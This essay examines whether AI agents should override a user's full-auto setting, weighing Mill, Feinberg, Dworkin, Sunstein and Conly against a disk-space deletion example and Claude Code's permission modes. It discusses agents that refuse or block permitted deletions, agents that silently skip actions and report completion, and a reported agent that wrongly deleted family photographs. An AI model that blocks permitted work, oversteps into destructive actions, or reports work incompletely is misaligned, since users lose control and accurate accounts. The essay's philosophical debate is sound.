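# Paternalism and user autonomy when AI agents override a full-auto setting

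## What it means to switch confirmations off and be asked anyway

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines agents as software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in some environment. A chatbot, by contrast, only writes text. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on a person's own computer. A language model produces a structured instruction, called a tool call, to do something such as read a file or run a command. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. A session can include hundreds of these rounds. The commands run with the user's privileges, so the agent can delete almost anything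 the user could.

A confirmation is a question that the user must answer before an agent's action can run. Agents ask mainly because models make mistakes and a request seldom settles everything that matters. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of deleting all the temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the user has organised her project, which no list of forbidden commands can capture. They examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. However, confirmations interrupt the user and hold up the work when she is away, and people who face too many stop reading them, a decline known as approval fatigue.

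Most products therefore let users choose how often the agent asks. At one end, the agent only proposes changes, and the user makes them. In the middle, it handles routine steps alone and asks about the consequential ones. At the other end, it acts without asking. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing with three levels, called assist, approve and autopilot. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user, from operator to observer. It treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent can still ask before every step.

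A full-auto setting here means any mode in which the agent acts without asking the user to approve each action. A user who turns it on waives confirmations. An override occurs when the agent or its software asks, delays, blocks or refuses anyway. The override may come from the model itself, from a fixed rule in the harness, or from a classifier, a second model that reviews each proposed action and allows or blocks it in the user's place. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems that also examines five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users cannot always control these guardrails.

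### The forms an override can take

Suppose a developer turns on full-auto and asks her agent to free disk space. The agent finds a large folder of old photographs with no backup and is about to delete it, but something stops the deletion. How much control this takes from her depends on what the software does next.

The agent may simply ask the developer a yes-or-no question and act on her answer. Every option stays open to her, and if she is at her desk, answering takes a few seconds. If she left the task running overnight, the question can hold up the work until morning, which is probably what she turned on the setting to avoid. The platform in *PegasusAI Studio* asks before it submits any workflow to run, even when the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

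A delay gives the user a fixed period in which to step in. If the deletion goes ahead when the time runs out, a user who does nothing gets what she chose, a little late. If the deletion is cancelled instead, the software treats her silence as a no. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses the second design for some dangerous deletions. It shows a countdown with the question, and if the user doesn't answer in time, it treats the deletion as denied and carries on with the rest of the task.

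Other software blocks the action and leaves the agent to find another route. The agent might free all the space the developer wanted by emptying a cache or removing old installation files, but the deletion would not happen, and she may learn about the substitution only if she reads the session record. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that works this way, returning the denial to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. This is meant to save the user time by not interrupting her, but it also takes away a decision she might have wanted to make.

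If the agent refuses outright, no answer from the user will lift the refusal while she stays in the same mode. She loses the agent's help, but she can usually still delete the folder by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions a category of actions that its classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action must leave the mode or run the command herself. A refusal would be a greater burden on someone who had no other way to reach the files or did not know the command.

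Finally, the software may silently narrow the permission, so that the setting appears to be on but covers less than the user believes. The agent skips the photographs, reports that it has finished, and never mentions the folder. The developer can still delete it herself, but she has no reason to think anything is left to do, so she can't contest the limit as she could a refusal. Anthropic's documentation describes a mild case, in which sessions on cloud machines ignore a settings file that selects the most permissive mode. No message tells the user this, although the menu does show which mode is running.

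### Paternalism, soft and hard, and nudges

The obvious complaint against all five is that they are paternalistic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests three conditions for the term. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something (or by omitting to do it) when:

- the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
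- the party acts without that person's consent;
- the party acts only because it believes that the act will improve the person's welfare, or in some way promote her interests, values or good.

Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. His clear cases include threatening force, lying, withholding information that a person has a right to, and imposing requirements. Blocking the deletion fits this list fairly easily, and silent narrowing comes close to withholding information. A single question is harder to place because the requirement it imposes is very small.

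Acting without someone's consent includes more than acting against her stated wishes, because a person who doesn't know what is being done to her neither consents nor objects. If the developer read that full-auto still asks about certain deletions and turned it on anyway, she has arguably agreed to those questions. She hasn't agreed to them if the product's maker promised her no questions at all.

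Dworkin himself asks whether the word "only" in the last condition is too strong, since people often interfere for several reasons at once. A company might stop the deletion to protect the developer's photographs, other people's files, or its own reputation. Only the first motive is paternalistic. The same prompt can therefore be paternalism in one product and not in another, depending on why its designers added it.

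Soft paternalism allows interference only to find out whether a choice is informed and voluntary, or only when it is not. Dworkin illustrates it with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage, then let him go if he does. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, does not limit the doctrine to the state and says that paternalism can be justifiable only when the person did not choose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way. Hard paternalism allows interference for a person's good, at least sometimes, even when the choice is informed and voluntary. Asking the developer a question that she can answer with a yes is compatible with the soft view, but refusing whatever she answers would be hard paternalism if the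 reason was her own good.

A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, while leaving every option open and easy to choose. The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose standard examples include healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria and automatic enrolment in a pension plan. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, la modalità auto ora è predefinita su Pro e Max* reports a test that resembles the disk-space case, though it does not say who ran it. Someone filled a folder with fake backups and asked the agent to clear out old ones left over from a migration months earlier, but the files were only hours old. The agent offered a menu with "wait, let me check" already selected and suggested another place to recover space. The user could still have chosen deletion with a keystroke or two.

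Dworkin doubts that nudges meet his first condition. A warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with the smoker's liberty, and he remarks that "benevolence" could replace "paternalism" in Thaler and Sunstein's account with little loss. If he is right, a preselected "wait" may be well meant, and even irritating, without being paternalistic in the traditional sense.

### Five versions of the disk-space example

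The example is realistic. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Deletions accounted for 39 percent of the 207 reports that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40 percent described losses that were wholly or partly permanent, and the researchers' example of a total loss is personal data without backups. People tend to report disasters and not uneventful sessions, so these shares don't measure how often agents delete things they should keep, but they do indicate what the damage looks like when it happens.

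Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked for permission to delete what it identified as temporary Office files, and he agreed. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that it deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photographs, using a command that bypassed the Trash. In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent explained that its script had mistaken the existing photo folder for a separate, empty one. Apple's support staff helped Davidov restore the files from iCloud. The case was widely reported but rests on his own account. It did not involve full-auto, because the agent asked for permission and he gave it, but the request described the wrong files. A confirmation can protect a user only to the extent that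 it correctly describes what the agent is about to do.

The developer's case comes in five versions, which differ in what she asked for, what she stands to lose, who else has a stake and how she came to be in full-auto:

- The named folder: she told the agent to delete the old photographs, and identified the folder herself.
- The unmentioned folder: she asked only for disk space, and the agent picked the photographs.
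- The container: the agent runs in a disposable container, an isolated environment that she can throw away and rebuild. The agent finds no backup there, but her originals are safe outside.
- The shared folder: her colleagues keep photographs in it too.
- The default: she never chose full-auto, because the product came with it switched on.

The developer has given the agent the same permission in both versions, but she requested this deletion only in the version where she named the folder. Users say they care about this difference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners based on interviews and a follow-up survey, found that people want to know whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it, as well as whether the agent has permission for it. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked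 for. Anthropic gives a similar example, adapted from its internal log of incidents. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a code project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only the local ones. Zhong and colleagues excluded reports in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action, so their figures apply to cases like this one but hardly at all to the named folder.

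An override has little to protect in the container. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* generally urges caution about agents that act with no user involvement, but it accepts that developing them carefully may be justified in a closed environment that cannot affect the outside world. However, the agent may not be able to tell that it is in a container, because the folder can look the same there as on the developer's own disk. An override there may therefore be a factual mistake that involves no disrespect for the developer.

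A deletion in the shared folder can also affect people who never agreed to switch confirmations off. The developer can give up her own protection against a bad deletion, but it is not obvious that she can give up theirs by changing a setting on her machine.

When confirmations are off by default, users may not have waived them at all. This situation has become common. In August 2026, Anthropic made the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans a mode in which a classifier replaces most confirmations. Users who had already set a different default kept it, and the others received a notice. Someone who reads the notice and carries on has made a choice of a sort, though a less deliberate one than a developer makes by seeking out the setting, and someone who dismisses it unread has perhaps made no choice.

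One can take three positions on these cases. The first is that once the user has waived confirmations, the agent should honour her choice and delete the folder without asking. The second is that the agent should still make a mild check, such as asking a single quick question, to guard against errors that people predictably make. The third is that the agent may check only for reasons other than protecting the user from herself, such as her colleagues' interest in the shared folder or real doubt about whether she asked for this deletion.

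## The case for doing what the user chose

The first position is that the agent should delete the folder without asking, because the developer chose an agent that doesn't ask. Its defenders need not think she chose well. They can draw on John Stuart Mill, who argued mainly that people manage their own lives better than outsiders would, and Joel Feinberg, who argued that people's lives are theirs to manage even when they do it badly. Both philosophers had the law and society in mind, but much of what they wrote also applies to someone who tells a machine to do a task without asking questions.

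### Mill: the user knows more and has more at stake

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that an adult of ordinary understanding should be free to do things that affect only herself, or that affect others only with their consent, and to take the consequences. He writes that no person may forbid another adult to do what she chooses with her own life for her own benefit, so the principle applies to private software companies as well as governments.

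One of Mill's reasons is that the person has the most at stake. Other people's interest in her well-being is trifling compared with her own, unless they have a strong personal attachment to her. The other reason is that she knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. People who interfere have to rely on "general presumptions", which may be false, or may be true of most people but not of her. His strongest argument against public interference in personal conduct is that "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

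A rule that makes the agent ask before any large deletion is a general presumption of this sort. Whoever wrote it had to guess, without knowing the individual user, that people about to lose a folder of photographs would want to be asked first. That is probably true of most users, but not of a developer who keeps the originals on a drive in her desk drawer. Only she knows that the files in the folder are copies, because nothing in the folder shows that the drive exists.

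However, Mill was thinking of a distant public, while the agent is closer to the situation, having just listed the files and looked for a backup. In the version where the developer asked only for disk space, the agent has information she lacks, namely that her photographs are about to be deleted. She still knows better than anyone how much they matter to her, but she can't use that knowledge if she hasn't heard about the deletion. Mill's argument is therefore strongest when she named the folder herself.

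He also allows a good deal of unrequested advice. Others may offer a person considerations to aid her judgment, and even force them on her attention, as long as she remains the final judge. An agent that displays a warning and carries on with the deletion stays within this limit. An agent that asks a yes-or-no question while she is at her desk nearly does too, because her answer settles the matter. If it asks at three in the morning, the work stops because she is asleep and can't answer.

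### Feinberg: the decision is hers even when it is a bad one

Mill's argument depends on facts about who judges best, and critics disputed those facts from the start. Dworkin's 1971 essay *Paternalism* cites the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen, who saw no proof that most adults know their interests so well, and pursue them so steadily, that compulsion could never help them. Dworkin concludes that Mill's appeal to good results supports a presumption against interference but cannot support a ban on it. He also finds in Mill the idea that being able to choose is good whether or not the choice is wise.

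Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, builds his whole account on something like this second idea. The text comes from lectures he later reused in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law Volume 3: Harm to Self*. He proposes that we think of a person's own affairs as we think of a sovereign state's territory. Other countries may not take over part of that territory just because they would run it better. A person's domain includes her body, her privacy, her land and movable property, and at least the major decisions about her life. The developer's disk and her own photographs fall inside it.

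Feinberg sets out four ways in which a person's right to decide could relate to her good:

- The right exists only because, and only so far as, deciding for herself promotes her good.
- Deciding for herself always does her more good than interference would, so the two never conflict.
- The right is basic, and others may not override it for her good even when they are correct about what her good is.
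- The right and her good both count, and one has to balance them case by case.

He places Mill mostly in the first group, though somewhat drawn to the second, and prefers the third himself. He writes that "there must be a right to err", and to take big risks, if self-rule is to mean anything.

On this view, even a small interference violates a person's autonomy, just as a single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty, though less seriously than jet fighters over the capital would. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that, as a result, a large harm to oneself does not justify coercion, and neither does the fact that very little coercion would prevent it. This matters for confirmation prompts because their defenders often point out how small they are. Feinberg was writing about coercion by the state, and a prompt that the developer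 can clear with a keystroke is barely coercion. Still, the software delays something she is entitled to do until she answers, so on a strict reading the prompt is a minor violation of her autonomy.

Feinberg noticed that this sounds excessive for small matters, such as whether to fasten a seat belt or wear a red shirt while hunting. He advised anyone who wants to allow interference in such matters to limit the domain to critical life decisions, rather than call small invasions harmless. A company could follow this advice and place disk cleaning outside the user's domain, but it would then have to accept that most of what people ask agents to do is outside that domain too.

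Mill and Feinberg agree as long as the developer is the better judge. But suppose she names the folder, knows there is no backup, and wants the pictures gone because they show a marriage that ended last month. Suppose also that the agent's maker has good evidence that most people who do this regret it within a year. Mill's argument from knowledge gets weaker as that evidence improves. He could answer that she may not be like most people and that overruling her does harm of its own, but his case would then depend on probabilities. Feinberg would still leave the decision to her. She might want to see the evidence, but the photographs belong to her and she is the one who would live with any regret.

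Feinberg's argument supports the developer less if she asked only for disk space. He says that someone who is simply mistaken about a fact would welcome being corrected. The developer has made no decision about the photographs. At most she has decided to risk the agent choosing badly, and Feinberg's argument protects that decision if she understood what she was risking.

### Delegation as a use of authority

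Mill and Feinberg mostly discuss people who act for themselves, whereas the developer has delegated the work to an agent. Her authority over the task includes deciding which questions come back to her. A question she ruled out therefore takes authority away from her, even though it also returns a decision to her. An employer who tells her assistant to book any hotel under a certain price without phoning her has decided how to use her own time. If the assistant phones about every hotel, she has to do the work she delegated.

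*Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) defends the decision to let someone else choose. People often prefer not to choose because their attention is limited, or they know they lack information or may be biased. Some would pay a trusted institution to choose for them. An institution that makes them choose anyway may be acting paternalistically, and Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism". He thinks asking people to choose is compatible with their liberty if they can decline and fall back on a default. By that test, a confirmation prompt that the user can't turn off is objectionable.

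For Sunstein, whether institutions should ask people to choose depends largely on how much effort the decision takes and how much harm a mistake would do them, so he could accept a question about irreplaceable photographs more easily than one about a temporary file. His argument shows that asking needs a justification too, which is easy to forget when asking seems polite.

Feinberg's political model suggests a stricter view. A state that grants a region home rule keeps all its authority, because the region holds only a privilege that the state can withdraw. The agent is in the same position as the region, because the developer lets it act on her files but keeps the power to decide when it must consult her. If it consults her after she has told it not to, it uses a power she never gave it.

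A developer who waives confirmations can still change her mind. She can switch them back on tomorrow, or interrupt the run if she is awake. She therefore gives away much less than a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill would not enforce that contract, because the man gives up every later use of his freedom in that one act.

Mill's description of the Russian Czar in the last chapter of *On Liberty* fits agents that block an action or quietly skip it. The Czar could send any official to Siberia but could not govern without his officials, who had a "tacit veto" over every decree because they could choose not to carry it out. A developer whose agent silently skips the photographs is in a similar position to the Czar until she finds out.

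The hotel example is weaker if the only room left is in the wrong city. An assistant who phones in that case is not obviously disobeying, because the employer wasn't thinking of that possibility when she gave the instruction. The argument from delegation covers only what the user delegated, and people rarely spell that out.

### A setting that people can plan around

People who turn on full-auto often plan around it. Suppose the developer starts a forty-step job at eleven at night so that the results will be ready for a meeting at nine. At the second step the agent asks whether to delete a folder, and it is still waiting in the morning with thirty-nine steps left. She could have answered in five seconds if she had been there, but now she has lost the night and may not have the results in time for the meeting. If she had known that the agent would ask about deletions, she could have cleared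 the disk before going to bed.

This complaint requires only that the maker offered a setting, described it in a certain way, and left the user to rely on that description. It doesn't depend on whether she is a good judge of her own interests or has final authority over them. Mill holds that someone who encourages another person to rely on him, by a promise or by his conduct, takes on new obligations to that person. Other considerations may outweigh these obligations, but he cannot ignore them. Mill was discussing contracts and marriage, where people have more at stake than a night's work, but his reasoning also applies here.

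Feinberg's view also explains why a company need not offer full-auto. He says that a person has a right to an operation she has chosen if the surgeon is willing. Similarly, nobody has a claim against a company that declines to build an agent that never asks for permission. A developer does have a claim if the company sells her an agent as one that never asks, and it then asks.

Some users treat unexpected questions as faults. An entry in the public bug tracker of Unity, which makes game-development software, describes an agent that keeps requesting permission although the user has enabled every autonomy option. The person who wrote it listed proceeding without repeated prompts as the expected behaviour, and so evidently saw the requests as a defect rather than a precaution. A single entry can't show how common the problem is.

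Users can be surprised by details that few would think to check. According to Anthropic's documentation, the most permissive mode of Claude Code has no effect if the user selects it in either of two settings files, and the session then starts in Manual mode. A user who has read this can select the mode another way, but one who hasn't may not discover the problem until the morning after an overnight run. Updates can also cause surprises. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, a guide on a software vendor's website, reports that since a release of 16 November a few more actions require approval even in that mode, and that the software denies them when nobody is there to answer. If that is right, a nightly job could work one week and fail the next although its owner had changed only the software version.

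The complaint is weaker when the developer didn't promise uninterrupted runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* offers longer tasks with fewer interruptions, and says that the user will eventually get a question if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. A run in that mode can still stall overnight, but a user who read the description can't say that Anthropic misled her.

The argument therefore supports settings that accurately describe what the agent will do, even if they are not permissive. A mode that always asked before deleting files without a backup would satisfy it, provided users knew it would ask. The developer was also relying on the agent to delete only junk. An agent that deletes her photographs upsets her plans more than one that stops to ask, so predictability is a reason to avoid surprise deletions as well as surprise questions.

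### Who takes the risk and who bears the loss

Mill thinks that in personal matters, the people who will live with the consequences should decide. Feinberg adds that a person is also responsible for choices that are her own. Some users of agents describe their position this way. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, recalls moving all his work into auto mode when it was still optional. He writes that he had switched it on and knew what it did, and "if it went wrong that was on me". A person in his position would bear the loss of any files, so he seems to have a better claim to decide than a company does.

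That claim holds only if he accepted the risk and the loss is his. Vonk himself thinks the situation changed when Anthropic made auto mode the default, because a default also applies to people who never thought about it. They would bear a loss they had not knowingly risked. In the shared folder, the developer accepts the risk, but her colleagues bear part of the loss. Mill argues that people should not be free to do as they like when acting for someone else, as though that person's affairs were their own. Nick Davidov's case raises the same problem, because the desktop he asked the agent to organise was his wife's.

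### Two objections

Someone might accept all this and still say that it doesn't apply to photographs lost by mistake. The developer wanted more disk space, and she wanted to keep her pictures. An agent that destroys them serves neither aim, while asking her first would have served both. Dworkin's essay could strengthen this objection. He compares a driver who thinks a seat belt isn't worth the trouble with one who thinks it is but doesn't wear it. Interfering with the second driver imposes no value on him that he doesn't already hold. Many people who turn on full-auto may be like him, because they know that agents sometimes delete the wrong things but have never acted on that knowledge.

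The reply is that the developer chose a way of working and accepted its risks, though she didn't choose this particular deletion. Suppose, with invented figures, that she leaves the agent running on two hundred nights. With confirmations on, twenty runs stall. With them off, none stalls, but one deletes something she would have wanted to keep. A reasonable person could prefer either. If she prefers the second, she accepts the lost files in exchange for twenty nights' work, and she may still think the trade fair when she discovers the loss. Feinberg observes that people who regret a choice don't always regret that nobody stopped them from making it.

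Dworkin accepts some paternalism but thinks people are entitled to take some very great risks. He would not ban mountain climbing, because a ban would end an activity that may be central to someone's life, whereas requiring a seat belt hardly affects driving. Asking the user for confirmation is like requiring a seat belt when she is at her desk, but it is closer to a ban when she is asleep, because it defeats her purpose in turning on the setting. Dworkin also requires legislators who want to interfere to prove how serious and how likely the harm is, and to choose the least restrictive way to prevent it. By that standard, one terrible story about lost photographs would not justify imposing a check on every user. However, this argument covers only risks the user actually accepted, and a developer who had thought about broken code but never about her photographs did not accept the risk of losing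 them.

The other objection comes from Mill's bridge example, which soft paternalists build on. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill lets a bystander seize him and turn him back, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If harm is only a danger and not a certainty, though, others may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* distinguishes a bad result from a defect in the decision that led to it, and treats the bridge as an example of the second, since the man doesn't realise it is unsafe.

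Much therefore depends on what the user knows. A developer who named the folder and knows that it has no backup is unlike the man at the bridge, because the agent has nothing to tell her. If she asked only for disk space, the comparison is strong, because she doesn't know which folder the agent has picked, and a warning that leaves the deletion running would reach her too late. Even then, it matters what she understood when she turned on the setting. If she knew that agents sometimes delete personal files, she is like a passenger who has told the driver not to wake her for any bridge. She is much closer to Mill's man if she thought the worst possible outcome was a broken build.

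## The case for a soft check on a risky choice

On the second position, the agent may delay the deletion long enough to ask the developer one quick question, even though she has waived confirmations. Its defenders can accept most of what Mill and Feinberg say about her authority over her own files. They argue that her authority applies to what she has decided, and that a setting she turned on last month may not show whether she has decided to delete these files.

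### From the bridge to the delete key

The bystander who seizes the man at Mill's bridge is guessing, since the man may know about the damage and want to cross anyway. Feinberg argues in *Legal Paternalism* (1971, partly reprinted in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*) that the bystander was right to stop him even if he hears the warning and still crosses, because most people do not wish to run such a risk and there was no quicker way to find out whether this man did. Likewise, if the developer says she does want the photographs deleted, that does not show that the agent was wrong to ask.

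Feinberg's principle is therefore soft paternalism applied to the state, and he treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A person takes a risk fully voluntarily if she knows all the relevant facts and nobody is pressuring her. Misinformation, haste, drink and compulsion all make a choice less voluntary. Someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs thinking it is salt is near the bottom of the scale, because he isn't choosing what he means to choose. The developer who asked only for disk space is almost as low on the scale, unless she knowingly accepted the risk of such a mistake.

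A defective choice justifies stopping someone only if the choice is also dangerous and there is a presumption that calm, informed people would not make it. Feinberg would therefore let a drunk man walk home along a safe street. By the same reasoning, an agent should not question a request to empty a cache, however distracted the user was when she typed it. The presumption is statistical and can be wrong about a particular person, so she must have a way to rebut it. In Feinberg's example, a man is about to chop off his own hand with an axe. A policeman may use force to stop him, and a tribunal should then find out whether he is calm, competent and free. The tribunal asks whether the choice is really his, not whether it is wise, and it should demand stricter proof the stronger the presumption is. People often delete old photographs on purpose, so a single keystroke should be enough to prove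 that the user means to delete hers.

Feinberg tests the idea on a patient who asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient says the drug is harmless, he is mistaken about what he would be taking, and Feinberg lets the state side with the doctor. If he says he wants to be harmed, that is odd enough to justify an inquiry. If he says the pleasure is worth the risk, Feinberg finds this reply the most troublesome, and would let it settle the matter unless the risk looks so unreasonable that one must doubt the choice is voluntary. Feinberg would have the state constantly confront smokers with the medical facts, and perhaps tax cigarettes, but not ban them.

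A developer could give the same three replies to an agent that has found no backup. She could insist that there is one, and she might be right, because the agent knows less about where she keeps her backups than a doctor knows about drugs. She could say that she wants the pictures gone, which is not odd. Or she could say that she would rather risk losing them than lose a night's work. A well-informed user gives this last reply when she turns on full-auto. If she had deletions like this one in mind, Feinberg's argument gives the agent no reason to ask again.

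A soft check is compatible with Feinberg's view that even a tiny intrusion violates a person's sovereignty, at least as Malm (2005) describes it. The protected realm contains the voluntary conduct of competent people, so stopping to find out whether conduct is voluntary does not itself violate their sovereignty. Allowing such a stop does depart from Mill, and *Mill versus Paternalism* calls Feinberg's principle "a very severe hedging" of the absolute ban that Mill intended. Mill's rule that a mere danger justifies only a warning is less of an obstacle here, because the loss is certain once the command runs, and the agent is unsure instead about whether the developer minds.

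In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg asks only that a choice be voluntary enough. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that this threshold rises as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse. Choosing a general setting may therefore be voluntary enough to cover deleting temporary files, which software can recreate, but not the only copy of a family's photographs. A check built on this view would depend more on whether anyone could undo the action than on how alarming the command looks.

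### Why full-auto invites mistakes

The argument so far depends on the claim that people who turn on full-auto often haven't chosen what happens next. Three common errors could give us reason to believe it.

The most obvious problem is overconfidence. A user judges the agent by the runs she has watched, and most of those went well. She also judges her instructions by what she meant. "Free up some space" seems clear to her because she knows she wants to keep her photographs, but she didn't include that in the request.

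She may also give too little weight to rare losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent destroys something valuable in one run out of 500. A user who has made 60 runs has about an 89 percent chance of having seen no such loss. She could then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the setting is safe, although her chance of at least one such loss over 500 runs is about 63 percent.

The remaining error comes from the timing of the user's choice. People tend to turn on full-auto while doing something specific, such as fixing a test in a project they can restore in seconds. The setting may stay on for months, and the user may have forgotten it by the time the agent reaches a folder of photographs. People usually decide better when calm, so a user who decides in advance not to be woken may choose more wisely than she would at three in the morning. But she made that earlier choice without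 knowing about this folder. A confirmation lets her decide with that knowledge, though by then she may be busy or impatient.

Product makers often respond to such errors with a warning. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, doubts that warnings are enough. She says that for most of their lives, people only "sort of know" the relevant facts. Motorcyclists who ride without helmets know that they are more likely to suffer a grave injury, but may not grasp how likely it is or imagine life afterwards. A developer who once read that agents can delete the wrong files could easily be in the same position. However, Conly draws on research into other kinds of choice, which does not show that software developers misjudge agents in the same way, and some developers understand the risk better than anyone.

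### Helping the mistaken without burdening the rest

A check that catches these errors will also interrupt people who made none. Two proposals from 2003 are meant to limit that burden. Sunstein and Thaler defended libertarian paternalism, the general approach that nudges put into practice. The economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed asymmetric paternalism, which favours measures that greatly help people who err and burden others very little.

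One can write the second idea as an inequality. Let *p* be the share of people who would otherwise make the mistake, *B* what each of them gains from the measure, and *C* what each of the rest loses. The measure is worth having if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. A question about a folder with no backup does well on this test when the user is at her desk and reads it, because *B* may be years of photographs and *C* is a few seconds. If she is asleep, *C* may be a night's work, and the question could fail it.

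This suggests a fairly narrow check. It should be rare, because most people asked about routine actions meant what they requested. The user should be able to clear it with one keystroke. It should state what the user may not know, that the agent is about to delete a particular folder and has found no other copy. If nobody answers, the agent should set the deletion aside and continue with whatever doesn't depend on it, so that an absent user loses as little as possible.

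Such a check may not be truly libertarian. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, discusses an employer who wants staff to save for retirement. The employer can enrol them unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make them choose before they can go on. Koralus notes that one could call the last option coercive, even though it sounds the most respectful, because staff can't get on with anything else until they fill in the form. A confirmation forces a choice in the same way, while a countdown is more like the other two options because something happens if the user does nothing. Koralus also points out that opting out has a hidden burden, since a person who never wanted to think about pensions must now spend time on the paperwork.

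Mill saw the same drawback. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he approves of a law requiring warning labels on poison, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. He rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make the poison sometimes impossible to get and always expensive. He also objects to limiting the number of beer houses to make drink harder to find, because this inconveniences everyone on account of the few who would abuse it. A notice that the agent is about to delete the photographs resembles the label, while a question that holds up the job until morning is more like the certificate.

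A defender of the soft check could answer that the beer-house rule aims to reduce drinking, while the question aims only to find out what the user wants. That is true as long as the designers accept that most users may answer yes. If they count every yes as a failure and make the question harder to get past, they are doing what Mill complained of.

### Conly and the check that nobody can switch off

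Conly would go further than Feinberg. She imagines a person about to drink anti-freeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would tell him, and if he refused to believe her, she would grab his arm. Many ordinary decisions seem to her essentially the same, because errors in thinking lead people to do things that are gravely bad for them, and telling them the facts doesn't cure the errors. She would ban cigarettes, for example. About 20 percent of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite years of public education and high prices, although she thinks most smokers wish they didn't.

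She bases her argument on the person's own goals. A smoker who wants a long life is defeating his own purpose, so a ban helps him achieve it. She judges an intervention only by whether it gives people more than it takes from them, counting the psychological burden of being overruled.

For agents, this would support a check that no setting can turn off. The developer wants to keep her photographs, but she also finds questions annoying. If the product lets her turn off the last one, she will probably do so and one day lose something she cares about. On Conly's view, the company does not wrong her by keeping the question, as long as the benefit to users outweighs the burden. Arneson makes the related argument that insisting on an absolute right against paternalism is fanatical when the good at stake is enormous and the interference slight.

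The check is still a question, so the developer who wants the photographs gone because of her divorce can press yes and have them deleted. A refusal would stop her. But Conly's reasoning may justify more than a question. She moves from education to incentives and from incentives to bans, each time because the milder measure leaves too many people making the mistake. By the same reasoning, if users press yes without reading, the software should block the deletion.

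There are reasons not to go as far as Conly here. She defends laws that a democratically elected government would pass, and the harms she has in mind include early death and ruinous debt. But a software company isn't elected, and losing photographs, though painful, seldom ruins a life. Her cost-benefit test would also have to include nights of stalled work, which the company never sees.

### How far the soft view holds up

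Arneson thinks that Feinberg's soft position faces two opposing objections. One opponent asks why voluntariness should matter so much, given that people can knowingly choose disaster. The other asks why a choice must be careful before others respect it. A sovereign state may base its economic policy on delusions without giving its neighbours a right to invade. A man who races his car on a foggy road may be acting in character, and may endorse the choice even if it ends badly. Some people use full-auto in this spirit and would resent being asked whether they had thought about it. A defender of the soft check must reply that a quick question doesn't demand careful thought, since people can answer it as recklessly as they like.

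A more practical difficulty is what designers can know. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that planners lack the knowledge they would need to correct people's errors. Feinberg's own list of what goes into judging a risk helps to show why:

- how likely the harm is;
- how serious it would be;
- how likely the action is to achieve the person's goal;
- how much that goal is worth to her;
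- whether she could reach it by a safer route.

An agent can estimate some of these by looking for copies of the folder and for other space to free. It cannot tell how much the developer values an uninterrupted night, which belongs to the item that Feinberg calls intimately personal. It also cannot see precautions such as the backup drive in her desk drawer.

This objection is strong against blocks and refusals, which replace the user's judgment with the designer's guess. It is weaker against a question, which lets the user supply the information the designer lacks. Someone still has to decide which actions trigger the question. If 98 out of 100 users answer yes, the question may be in the wrong place, although some of those users may not have read it.

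Rizzo and Whitman also argue that mild paternalism tends to expand gradually. Pope distinguishes an empirical form of this slippery-slope argument from a logical form, in which whatever justifies the small measure also justifies the large one. Feinberg remarked that someone who starts on this path must find a way to stop short of banning whiskey and fried food. He stops at voluntary choices. Conly thinks there is no natural stopping place, because there is no sharp line between being informed and uninformed, or between discouraging an act and preventing it. She regards this as a reason to accept more paternalism, but others could take it as a reason to refuse the first step.

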